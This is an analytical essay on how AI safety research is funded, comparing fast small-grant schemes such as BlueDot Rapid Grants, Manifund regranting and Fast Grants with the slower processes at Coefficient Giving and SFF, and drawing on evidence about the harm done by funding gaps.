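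The survey's results would apply best to AI safety grants for professors. Grants paid only about a sixth of the average respondent's salary, and the hypothetical grant came on top of money respondents already had. An independent researcher who lives on a single grant would stay employed for longer if the grant were longer. Myers's explanation for the weak effect on untenured professors, that their job ends before the grant does, wouldn't apply. Length could therefore matter considerably more to that researcher than it did to the respondents, but the survey included nobody in that position.

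### When renewal money arrives late

A team with a five-year grant can still run out of money if the decision on its next grant is slow. *Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023) used spending records from 31 American universities to study labs whose R01 grants were all eventually renewed. For a little over a fifth of them, the new money came more than 30 days after the old grant ended, and the study compared these labs with those whose renewals came on time.

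Labs with only one R01 began to cut spending three months before the old grant ended, and in the worst month they spent 96% less than the comparison labs. Their spending caught up about nine months after the grant ended. From three months before the end of the grant to a year after, they spent 52% less in total. In the first month after the grant ended, they paid 87% fewer people from their NIH grants. Part of the early difference probably arose because labs with prompt renewals started spending their new money early, which the NIH allows up to 90 days ahead.

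Labs with several R01s kept their spending steady, though they too paid about 22% fewer people in that first month. A second grant, even for a different project, seems to work as insurance.

Tham found no clear effect on publications. Scientists may have used the gap to write and think, or their universities may have covered some of the costs. Paper counts may also be too crude to show the effect of a few lost months. The records don't include universities' own money, so some of the people who disappeared from the grants may have stayed in the lab. The NIH also didn't assign delays at random and may have renewed its favourite projects first, which would matter more for the results on publications than for those on spending.

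A later paper, *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), tracked lab staff by linking university payrolls to tax and census records. For people in labs with one R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance of not working in the United States by three percentage points, an increase of 40%. About half of those whom the gaps pushed out of US employment seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues with continuous funding. Trainees were among the worst affected. All these labs had won their renewals, so the losses came from the timing of the money rather than from a judgement that the work should stop.

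An AI safety nonprofit with one main funder is in much the same position as a lab with one R01, though it may be better protected if it has reserves. But its researchers could probably find well-paid work at an AI company faster than a biologist could find another lab. Some would keep working on safety there, so the field wouldn't lose everyone the nonprofit lost.

A few months of bridge funding is a cheap way to spare organisations from laying people off while they wait for a renewal decision. In a comment on the later study, the Good Science Project suggests that the NIH could support labs that have only one R01 for up to six months after the grant ends, and deduct the cost from the renewal. For an organisation that spends $1 million a year, six months of support would cost the funder at most $500,000, and only if it decided not to renew.

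Shortages of grantmakers can cause funding gaps at government funders too. HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* reported in April 2026 that one NIH institute might leave as much as $500 million unspent because it had too few staff to process grants. The health department partly blamed the delays on an earlier government shutdown and said that timing had returned to normal.

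### Fast Grants

Fast Grants is the best-known experiment in quick funding decisions, and some AI safety programmes have since used it as a model. The economist Tyler Cowen, the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched it in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research, about ten days after having the idea. They describe it in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), an essay for the venture-capital firm a16z.

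Applicants filled in a form that took less than half an hour. They had to run their own lab or research programme and already be working on COVID-19. Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* reports that they could ask for $10,000 to $500,000, and that the work had to be able to help within six months. At least three reviewers read each application that won money, but strong support from one or two could be enough. This gave unusual ideas a better chance than averaging the scores would. *Choose Your Moments* notes that novel proposals are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer.

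Fast Grants made its first grants within 48 hours and later ones within two weeks. Its founders put the NIH's usual time at 200 to 600 days. During 2020 they raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants, averaging about $190,000 each. More than 6,000 people applied, so roughly 4% succeeded. The 20 reviewers each spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the programme, so each application got about four to eight minutes of review in total.

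They could work this quickly partly because universities had already done much of the checking. Every eligible applicant had a lab and a research record. The reviewers gave no formal credit for a famous university, but a large share of the grants still went to the top twenty universities. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, though they don't recommend 48-hour decisions for every purpose. An AI safety funder could expect similar results from established researchers who want to redirect work they already know how to do. It would know much less about a newcomer with no lab or publications, and couldn't learn enough about them in a four-minute review.

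Some of the grants paid for clearly useful work. A team at Yale showed that saliva tests could detect COVID-19 as well as nasal swabs. Grants to sequencing labs helped increase American tracking of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. About 356 papers had credited the programme by the time of the essay. But the founders say the programme made no difference to the timing of vaccines, which mattered most.

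The programme's founders asked recipients what difference the speed of the grants had made. Of the 81 who took part, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. These answers are weak evidence because recipients have reason to be grateful, may hope for more money, and can't know who else would have funded them. The 81 respondents are also fewer than a third of the number of grants, and recipients with little to report may have been less likely to answer. The founders think most recipients might eventually have found the money elsewhere. Their best guess is that the programme brought some important work forward by about six months.

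Thousands of scientists applied and were rejected, and some of them must have come close to getting a grant. The founders could have estimated what the grants achieved much better by checking how many of these close applicants did the work anyway, and how much later. AI safety funders that make rapid grants could do the same with their own rejected applicants.

In the same survey, 78% of respondents said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely, and 81% said their research would become more ambitious. Myers and Tham found only small effects, but they tested something different, varying the length and size of a grant that professors could already spend on any research project. Freedom to choose the research may matter more than the grant's length or size, which would also fit the Howard Hughes results.

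Quick decisions sometimes achieved little because the next step was slow. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and other internal committees took too long to approve them. AI safety research rarely needs clinical trials, but a team approved within two days may still wait weeks for legal checks and payment.

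## How do grants decided within days work, and what do they pay for?

Some AI safety funders have shortened the time they take to pay grants as well as to decide on them. When a grant is urgent, Manifund can get money into the recipient's bank account less than a week after one of its grantmakers recommends it. BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, has paid far more people through a simpler scheme called Rapid Grants, where decisions take about five days.

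### BlueDot's Rapid Grants

In November 2026, applicants to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* spent about 15 minutes on a form describing a plan and a budget of up to $20,000. BlueDot decided in five days on average. Successful applicants then submitted a claim online, and BlueDot ran any checks it needed and paid the whole sum at once. Recipients needed written approval for material changes to the plan and had to send a short report within 60 days of finishing.

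The scheme began in 2024 with much smaller sums. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* was open only to people taking or teaching its courses, and BlueDot expected most grants to be between £50 and £1,000. It aimed to reply within two working days, a target it later relaxed to five. Once BlueDot had confirmed which costs it would cover, applicants paid for those things themselves and claimed the money back, usually receiving it within five working days. Anyone who dropped their project didn't claim. BlueDot would not normally pay for the applicant's time, a laptop or meals.

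The scheme grew very quickly in 2026. When BlueDot Impact raised the cap to $10,000 that spring, it had made 77 grants over the previous few months. *BlueDot Impact Rapid Grants 2026* (2026), a listing on Opportunities for Youth, gave a slightly higher count on 22 April.

| Date | Grants made | Total | Average grant | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 77 | Over $50,000 | About $650 | $10,000 (newly raised) |
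| 22 April 2026 | At least 88 | Over $91,000 | About $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 23 November 2026 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | About $3,200 | $20,000 |

BlueDot therefore made about 40 grants a week between late April and late November. The count on its page had risen to 1,362 a day later. Rapid Grants alone now total more than the $4 million that BlueDot was expected to give away in all of 2026.

BlueDot has also widened what it pays for. In the spring, most of the money went on compute (rented computer time) and API credits, which are prepaid use of an AI company's models. Recipients typically got a few hundred dollars to test models, train small ones or repeat published safety experiments. BlueDot looked for work already in progress that was held up by a specific cost. By November it would also pay living costs and fund time to explore something new.

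This makes the grants harder to check. BlueDot can ask for a receipt for a rented graphics processor, but there is no comparable proof that someone spent two weeks thinking hard about a research question. BlueDot also now pays before the work is done, so it no longer has the protection of reimbursement. The change does help people who couldn't have paid the costs up front, who were probably the ones who most needed the old scheme. BlueDot still excludes some applicants because it can't send money to India, China and about twenty other countries.

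### What replaces a full review

*What's wrong with grantmaking* says that a grantmaker doing a full review wants to know how competent the applicant is, whether they can carry out the plan, and how strongly former colleagues endorse them. Such a review would be out of proportion for most Rapid Grants. If an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, the 20 hours that Coefficient Giving reports for a typical investigation would cost $1,000, nearly a third of the average grant.

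The funder's time matters even more. Luke Muehlhauser puts the money moved by a new Coefficient grantmaker at $30 million a year, or about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, the grantmaker would have to process a $3,200 grant in 13 minutes. Large funders therefore have good reason to leave these grants to others, even when they like the projects.

BlueDot can be quick partly because it has often seen the applicant's work already. It tells applicants that course participants, alumni, facilitators and active members of the field are more likely to succeed, although anyone can apply. The course does some of the vetting that universities did for Fast Grants, the COVID-19 programme. BlueDot said in the spring that it might add a short call for requests above $5,000. If it misjudges an applicant, it loses about $3,200 on average and at most $20,000.

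### One person decides, in public

For 2025, Manifund offered each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000 and suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Most regrantors were researchers or managers with other jobs, such as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Manifund hoped they would spend at least five hours a month on regranting.

A regrant usually starts with a conversation. The regrantor decides alone and writes a public explanation. Manifund then checks that the grant is genuine, legal and within its mission, and releases the money. When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, it expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. People who don't know a regrantor can post a project on the site and hope that one funds it.

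Letting one person decide saves the time a committee would need and, as at Fast Grants, gives unusual projects a better chance. The danger is that nobody else has to agree. Publicity is meant to make up for this, and it had some effect on at least one regrantor. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Joel Becker describes scrutinising these grants much more closely than earlier personal donations. Becker attributes this mostly to social pressure, including a wish not to look foolish in front of professional peers, and less to the larger sums.

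By July 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The list of all 146 grants in the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, shows that regrantors followed the suggested range only loosely. Half the grants were for about $6,500 or less, and more than a third were below $5,000. But ten grants of $50,000 or more accounted for about two fifths of the money. Nanda gave the research organisation Forethought $200,000 in a single grant.

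Some people now make fast grants with their own money. The AI researcher Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of small grants and launched a programme the same day. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* reported in July 2026 that Gao had already made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical safety work.

### A fast round and a fast fund

The platform grantmaking.ai tried to keep much of this speed while comparing applications against each other. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a $1 million round that opened on 29 June for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applicants who met the priority deadline of 13 July were due an answer by 28 July, 15 to 29 days after they applied. Applications were mostly public. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, and winners had to post quarterly updates.

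A month is slow compared with BlueDot's five days, but it let the three reviewers choose the better of two similar projects before spending the money. A funder that decides on each application as it arrives can't compare it with later ones. At those grant sizes, the round could fund 20 to 200 projects.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes grants quickly, and not only small ones. It pools money from several donors, and JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, has run it since it began in September 2023. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* page lists an early total of $10 million raised. By December 2026, the fund had raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Through Manifund, it funded 46 projects with $4.6 million, an average of about $100,000 each.

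As of March 2025, AISTOF had no application form. According to a draft profile from Manifold Markets (2025), Zhang approached people about funding, or they approached Zhang. This removes the wait for a deadline, but only for people who know whom to contact. AISTOF's grants vary widely in size. One on Manifund gave $13,000 to an American PhD student moving to Britain for a temporary government job. The fund has also backed the £27 million Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That project used a much slower process to choose its first 60 recipients from more than 800 applications.

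| Programme | Usual size | Who decides | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Average $3,200, cap $20,000 | BlueDot | About 5 days to a decision |
| Manifund regrants, 2025 cycle | Half at or below about $6,500, largest $200,000 | One regrantor | Under a week from recommendation to payment, if urgent |
| grantmaking.ai round | $5,000 to $50,000 | Three reviewers | 15 to 29 days to a decision, if on time |
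| AISTOF | About $100,000 through Manifund | A fund manager | No deadlines |

### Where speed is worth most

In the earlier model with a three-year median, cutting the wait for a grant from three months to five days raises a project's expected value by only about 6%. Speed is worth far more when late money is useless. The 2025 regrants include $502 for a researcher to travel from China to a conference on controlling AI systems, and $600 for someone who urgently needed a top-up to present a poster in Tokyo.

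Regrantors also filled funding gaps like those that make biomedical labs lose staff. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, was due to run out of money in June 2025, and four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month. In April 2026 Becker gave $150,000 in bridge funding to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney. A larger funder might have made the same grants, but an organisation about to miss payroll can't wait several months for a decision.

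These grants don't cover living costs for long. The regrantor Marius Hobbhahn gave $20,000, in two instalments, for three months of full-time work on Inspect, an open-source tool for testing AI models. At that rate, a grant at BlueDot's cap would cover three months, and its average grant about two weeks.

Companies can also give compute directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models, to people doing safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Credits are hard to misspend, but recipients need other funding for living expenses such as rent.

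### What the grants have achieved

BlueDot's totals count grants and dollars, not finished projects. Manifund offers better evidence because its first regrants are now three years old. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes six successes, some of which started with very little money:

- Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 for five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of one of Anthropic's models.
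- Neuronpedia got its first funding, $2,500, for what was then a game. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools to study what happens inside AI models.
- A PhD student and an undergraduate received $190,000 to pay consultants for 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge. Researchers who try to remove such knowledge from models now use the questions as a standard test.

Manifund's main example is Timaeus, a research organisation that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. It later merged with Resolution, and the combined organisation received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. Manifund calculates that if its regrant had been an early investor's stake in a company, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole programme has cost.

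This calculation isn't very informative. Later funding shows that other funders were impressed, which is only some evidence of good research. Much of the $160 million also presumably reflects what Resolution brought to the merger. Manifund chose its examples in hindsight, while trying to raise money. It admits that one of them, a $335,000 contribution to the testing organisation Apollo Research, is less exciting because Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere.

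The smaller cases are more persuasive on the narrower question of whether quick money can start work that wouldn't otherwise have started. Long was unsure whether to ask for support at all. Becker says that three of the eight grantees on an early list, including Long, asked for funding only because of Becker. Becker also turned down some promising projects because better-informed funders could judge them, and all of those projects found money elsewhere. Regrants to those projects might therefore have changed little, while the grants to people who hadn't thought of applying probably changed a good deal.

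### Thin projects

A scheme that pays for two weeks of work will produce many small projects, and some will be forgettable. Researchers may also learn to propose whatever fits the form. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) argues more generally that jobs and funding in AI safety favour unambitious research. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that ambition isn't a virtue in itself. He thinks the ambitious effort to reverse-engineer AI models was probably bad for the field, because it occupied people who could have done something more useful.

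Funders of early work usually argue that a few large successes justify the rest. EA Funds, which launched a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, expects most of its early grants to produce little or nothing. This approach is reasonable, and a $3,200 grant is a cheap way to find out whether someone can do research. But the approach works only if someone notices the successes and funds them further, and if the funder eventually compares them with the full list of grants. Three of Manifund's six examples received more than $140,000 each, so they are weak evidence of what a typical small regrant achieves.

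### Favouring people the grantmaker knows

Manifund advises regrantors to make "local" grants, within their own networks, because larger funders are less likely to know about these opportunities. Several of the 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo, had received grants themselves, so an outsider could fairly call regrantors and recipients a closed group.

Regranting has gone wrong before, according to *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded a large regranting programme in 2022, before the exchange collapsed in a fraud. Young has heard that groups of friends began performing for regrantors, and that one regrantor favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but the temptation they describe is plausible. Young wants stricter reporting of conflicts of interest.

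Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, replied that the biggest mistakes of 2022 were things people failed to do. Chen also pointed out that FTX kept its regrantors' names private, while Manifund publishes them. Publication does reveal some conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, the public note disclosed that Mangla's employer was working with Lightcone on new projects.

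Becker's experience suggests that personal connections may matter less than either side assumes. Becker expected a large professional network to be an advantage, but only one of the eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge. Eight grants by one person are too few to be conclusive, and even with disclosure, the public record shows who received money but not who never met a regrantor. The open round at grantmaking.ai helped reach such people, though all three of its reviewers were Manifund regrantors.

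### Getting a second grant

A good two-week project has limited use if nobody funds the next six months. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants show how suddenly a source of funding can change. In 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than humans, which it thought could arrive within ten years. Neuronpedia was among the recipients. In May 2024 the Superalignment team's two leaders left, and OpenAI disbanded the rest of the team, about 25 people according to Fortune (2024). A recipient who wanted to continue would probably have had to start again with people who didn't know the work.

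OpenAI continued to fund outside safety research. It contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes another programme that began in 2026. But neither programme renews the earlier grants.

Regrantors' budgets are uncertain too. In September 2026, Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* was still discussing what Manifund would do if it raised $2 million for the next cycle. A regrantor can more reliably offer a public recommendation. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* recounts that Timaeus's first regrantor endorsed it on the site, and two others then added money. Becker reports that most of the early recipients later won significant funding from others.

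BlueDot Impact also offers its own larger grants as a next step after Rapid Grants. Its *Grants* page lists awards of $20,000 to $200,000 for people moving into the field full-time, for journalists and other media work, and for new organisations. By late November it had made 114 of these larger grants, averaging about $67,000, and about twelve times as many Rapid Grants. It decides on the media and new-organisation grants in about four weeks. A new organisation's grant covers its first 6 to 12 months, so its founders may have to approach a larger funder almost as soon as they have hired anyone.

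## How did the larger funders cut their decision times, and what did they give up?

Organisations that need more than a small grant have to apply to the larger funders, and until recently they could expect to wait months for an answer. These funders had few people to read proposals and checked each one in detail. In 2026 Coefficient Giving cut back the checking, which gave some applicants a much faster route to a grant. It had also closed an open call for proposals to free its staff for other work, so other applicants lost their route.

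### Why decisions took months

The main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. One applicant asked SFF for up to $1.2 million and waited about five months to learn it would get $90,000. SFF was changing its procedures that year, and decisions had taken two to three months in earlier years.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, was usually faster. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. The median doesn't show how long the slowest responses took, which an applicant deciding whether to turn down another job also needs to know.

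Part of the explanation is that very few people investigate AI safety grants. Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that there are 30 to 60 in the world. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the estimate, but Coefficient's technical safety team had just three grant investigators in late 2025, according to one of them, Jake Mendel, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject proposals that were probably good enough to fund, or leave them in the queue too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them.

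Investigations also take a long time because grantmakers try to improve proposals as well as judge them. They may suggest a bigger budget, a different length or an extra hire. Mendel describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 of computing power for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try something more ambitious. The two later founded Theorem, which works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A funder that approved the $10,000 in five days would have saved Gross some time, but might never have had the conversations that led to Theorem.

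Once convinced that a grant is good, the investigator has to convince the people who approve it. Hazell points out that a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on the subject, but not to a chief executive with many other duties. If there are several approvers, the investigator may have to make the same case several times.

### What Coefficient Giving changed

Coefficient Giving announced in September 2026 that it had shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient also dropped steps that were adding delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. Two of its staff, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, had led a project that spring to speed up the process. The wait times in Coefficient's guide for applicants date from the same spring and may overstate how long applicants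 now wait.

The announcement's main example is a grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner who is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. It took only about six weeks to approve its much larger grant to the alignment organisation Resolution.

Coefficient picked the Tsimerman example itself and gave no new average, so an ordinary applicant shouldn't expect an answer in 12 days. Tsimerman was also unusually easy to check, because a Fields Medal settles any question about mathematical ability. The medal is weaker evidence that Tsimerman can run an institute, or that mathematicians will do useful safety work there. But Coefficient probably couldn't have learned much more about either in three months, and since this was an initial grant, it can see how the institute does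 before giving more.

The 12 days don't include payment. In 2024, even the shortest median payment delay at Coefficient was 22 days. If delays are still that long, a recipient who gets a very fast decision will wait longer for the money than for the decision.

Coefficient committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August.

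Coefficient's giving nearly tripled in a year, and that growth probably matters more than the shorter waits. In the earlier model with a three-year median, cutting a decision from two months to 12 days makes a project about 3% more valuable, and cutting it from five months adds about 9%. Shorter investigations also help giving grow, because each grantmaker can get through more grants.

Suppose a grantmaker has 1,200 hours a year for investigations. It can do 20 that take 60 hours each, or 40 that take 30 hours each. If the rushed grants are on average 20% less valuable, the grantmaker still produces 60% more value in total by doing 40, provided that there are another 20 proposals of about the same quality and money to fund them.

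We can't tell how much of the growth came from faster investigations. Coefficient has also been making bigger grants, which move more money for each hour of staff time. Most of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made for reducing catastrophic risks were made in 2026. Hiring also contributed, at least in 2025, when Mendel's team tripled its headcount and its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million. The team thinks these grants were about as good per dollar as before, though it was judging its own work.

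### The call for proposals that closed

Coefficient funds proposals that people send in, renewals for organisations it already supports, and new organisations that its own staff think should exist. It creates these new organisations through active grantmaking, in which a grantmaker identifies a gap, looks for a founder and helps them get started.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (posting as lukeprog, 2026) wrote that the team had moved towards active grantmaking as its timelines shortened. Many important gaps had still drawn no good applications. For example, Muehlhauser wanted a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialist auditors to check them. But active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, and the team had to close a request for proposals (RFP) to make the change, though Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both.

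The request for proposals (RFP) was almost certainly Coefficient Giving's call for work on AI governance. Hazell, who worked on the same team, wrote in March that Coefficient had paused this call partly to free staff for active grantmaking. Granted AI, a grants database, reproduces a notice that the call closed on 25 January 2026. A listing for the call gave the same date as the deadline, so applicants had some warning.

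Individuals and organisations anywhere in the world could apply to this call. According to Coefficient Giving's page for the call, they could send a short expression of interest for a research project or a training programme, among other things. When it closed, policy researchers who knew no grantmakers lost a clear way to approach the largest funder in the field, and those who can't get a first conversation don't benefit from faster decisions.

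EA Funds argues for keeping applications open because they bring in projects that nobody thought to ask for. A funder that starts with its own view of what should exist will do well with ideas it already knows about, but EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to come from open applications. It has an interest in the argument, since it was raising money for a fund that accepts them. Still, Coefficient's history suggests that promising projects can be hard to recognise. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

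Active grantmaking still makes sense when nobody is applying to do something important. Muehlhauser says it has had strong success so far, but gives no figures. Its record matters because open calls can also be quick. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a $10 million call about what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. The first application takes under an hour, and Astralis promised a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. The call gave some governance researchers another place to apply, but only on that subject and only until 23 October.

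Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) has since invited founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Coefficient particularly hopes to attract staff from the leading AI companies, so the project is a poor option for a researcher who needs a year's salary to write about export controls.

Coefficient's 2025 call for technical safety research is a separate programme, and neither Muehlhauser nor Hazell mentions closing it to free staff. Granted AI lists a fairly quick timetable, in which applicants sent 300 words, heard back within two weeks and, if invited to submit a full proposal, got a decision about two months later. In late 2025 Mendel still referred people to the call as a guide to the projects the team wanted, though the call may no longer have been open to applications.

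A third call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting, stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund. It still planned to evaluate the proposals it had received, but to fund fewer than it had originally announced, which shows that a funder may scale back an open call after people have spent time applying.

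### Too few grantmakers, or too much investigation?

Muehlhauser's post was a job advertisement, and readers challenged its central claim that a shortage of grantmakers was holding the field back. Scott Alexander, author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, named five organisations that could use another $10 million, including METR, Apollo and MATS. Alexander has occasionally been a temporary grantmaker for SFF, where people with other jobs investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued under the post that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that SFF should stop using it if it doesn't.

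Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can be short of money for several reasons. It may be looking for funders other than Coefficient. Coefficient may think that more money would do some good, but less than it would elsewhere. Or the organisation may have found new uses for money since its last grant, and Coefficient's staff haven't had time to look at them. Some organisations were waiting in the queue.

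More grantmakers would help with the queue and the out-of-date budgets, but wouldn't help organisations whose plans fall below Coefficient's standard. Muehlhauser also expected most of the new staff time to go into strategy and finding founders, so even a successful hiring round might not do much for the organisations on Alexander's list. Another commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of these reasons applied to each organisation. This would take almost no effort, and SFF could then fund good applicants that Coefficient had no time to look at.

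Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. Abramovitch estimated that 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has only about three organisations to cover. Many of the 1,400 also work for AI companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker posting as cb thought 1,400 was too low, and said the better comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. cb also pointed out that even a renewal can involve helping an organisation with its strategy or an important hire. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and suggested that if there is more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

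This calculation is less damaging than it looks, because a grantmaker who already supports three organisations may spend most of the year finding a fourth, and the ratio leaves out the proposals they turn down.

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less instead of hiring more. Buhl's impression was that its grantmakers spend a lot of time forming their own detailed view of each grant. Buhl also doubted the value of recruiting founders because, in Buhl's experience of helping to start new projects, it is usually better to found one organisation yourself than to get others to found two. In late June, Hazell replied that funders in the field seemed to be investigating less rigorously than a year earlier, but stressed that this was a personal impression. Coefficient's September announcement supports this impression, since Coefficient had by then shortened its investigations,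 though it was still hiring.

Coefficient could also hire more people by lowering its hiring bar. Muehlhauser said it had extended the deadline for these jobs because too few people had applied, but according to a rejection email that an applicant later posted, over 1,500 had. Both can be true if few of the 1,500 were suitable. Coefficient sets a high bar partly because managers have little time to train people, which led one commenter to suggest hiring more managers. Hazell gives a better reason for caution. A manager can read a researcher's paper before it is published, but a grantmaker's judgement is harder to check quickly, and mistakes can do more harm. Even so, Hazell thinks Coefficient has probably hired too slowly, and Mendel accepts that it may have set the bar too high. Muehlhauser mentions four people the team hired straight from university or around graduate school who all moved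 a great deal of money within 18 months.

In July the researcher Aaron Scher argued that the dispute depends on whether active grantmaking works. If strong applicants are plentiful, existing grantmakers can fund more of them with less checking. If they are scarce, extra grantmakers help only if they can create good projects, and Scher had seen no evidence that they can do this reliably. The Theorem case is some evidence that they can, but it began with a researcher's request rather than a search for a founder.

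Funders do seem to receive more good applications than they fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose SFF's grants four times, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had much better opportunities than before. Mowshowitz would have happily given their choices "vastly more money" than the round had. Together with Hazell's account of good proposals stuck in a queue, this makes a fairly strong case that Coefficient was right to investigate less. It also makes closing the governance call look more questionable, since the call brought in such proposals. Muehlhauser may have known that the call's proposals were mostly weak, but the post doesn't make that case.

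Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and could use its records to check whether the ones it investigated for longest turned out better than similar grants it approved quickly.

### How SFF compares applications

Coefficient usually judges proposals individually against its own standard. SFF instead collects applications until a deadline and compares them using a method called the S-process. Each evaluator, called a recommender, states how valuable extra money would be to each project and how quickly that value falls as the project gets more money.

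In an invented example, an evaluator thinks the first $200,000 for project A is worth ten points per dollar and anything beyond that is worth four. Project B's first $300,000 is worth six. If the evaluator has $500,000 to give, the software allocates $200,000 to A and $300,000 to B. If a donor adds another $100,000, it goes to A. The evaluator doesn't need to know the budget in advance or redo the work when it changes.

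This is a sensible way to divide money, but it gives evaluators a lot to read. The 2026 round had over 200 applications, even after SFF removed those that hadn't received an initial endorsement. SFF asks each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, an average of about nine minutes per application, though some applications get much more. Mowshowitz consistently spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process was breaking down. Applicants can wait months for a decision, but evaluators spend only a small part of that time on any one application.

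SFF also has a faster route. It gives some people budgets to make speculation grants before the main round. Applications have normally needed a speculation grant to enter that round on equal terms, though evaluators can let in applications without one. Much of the filtering for the slower comparison therefore depends on one person's quick judgement.

In 2023 Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped build the S-process software, tried a shorter version called Lightspeed Grants. According to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the application should take one to two hours, and about five evaluators would choose the grants. Tallinn was again the main funder. Lightcone aimed to decide within 60 days instead of five months, and SFF's speculation grantors could support urgent projects sooner.

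### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone's newest attempt is Lightcone Commons, a platform that any large donor can join. Oliver Habryka announced it in July in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), with plans for a round every three months. He expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. The donors included Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient mostly gives away, so people outside Coefficient now also decide where some of it goes.

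Each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them, and donors can follow one or more evaluators or choose projects themselves. Donors who want the same project share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while a second has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Donors also pay a 5% fee, made up of 2% for evaluators and 3% for Lightcone.

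Evaluators don't have to look at every application, which should reduce the workload that overwhelmed SFF. Mowshowitz, who is also an evaluator for the new platform and so earns part of the fee, plans by default to skip projects outside their own interests. This will make the comparison less complete, and a project outside every evaluator's speciality could get no serious attention.

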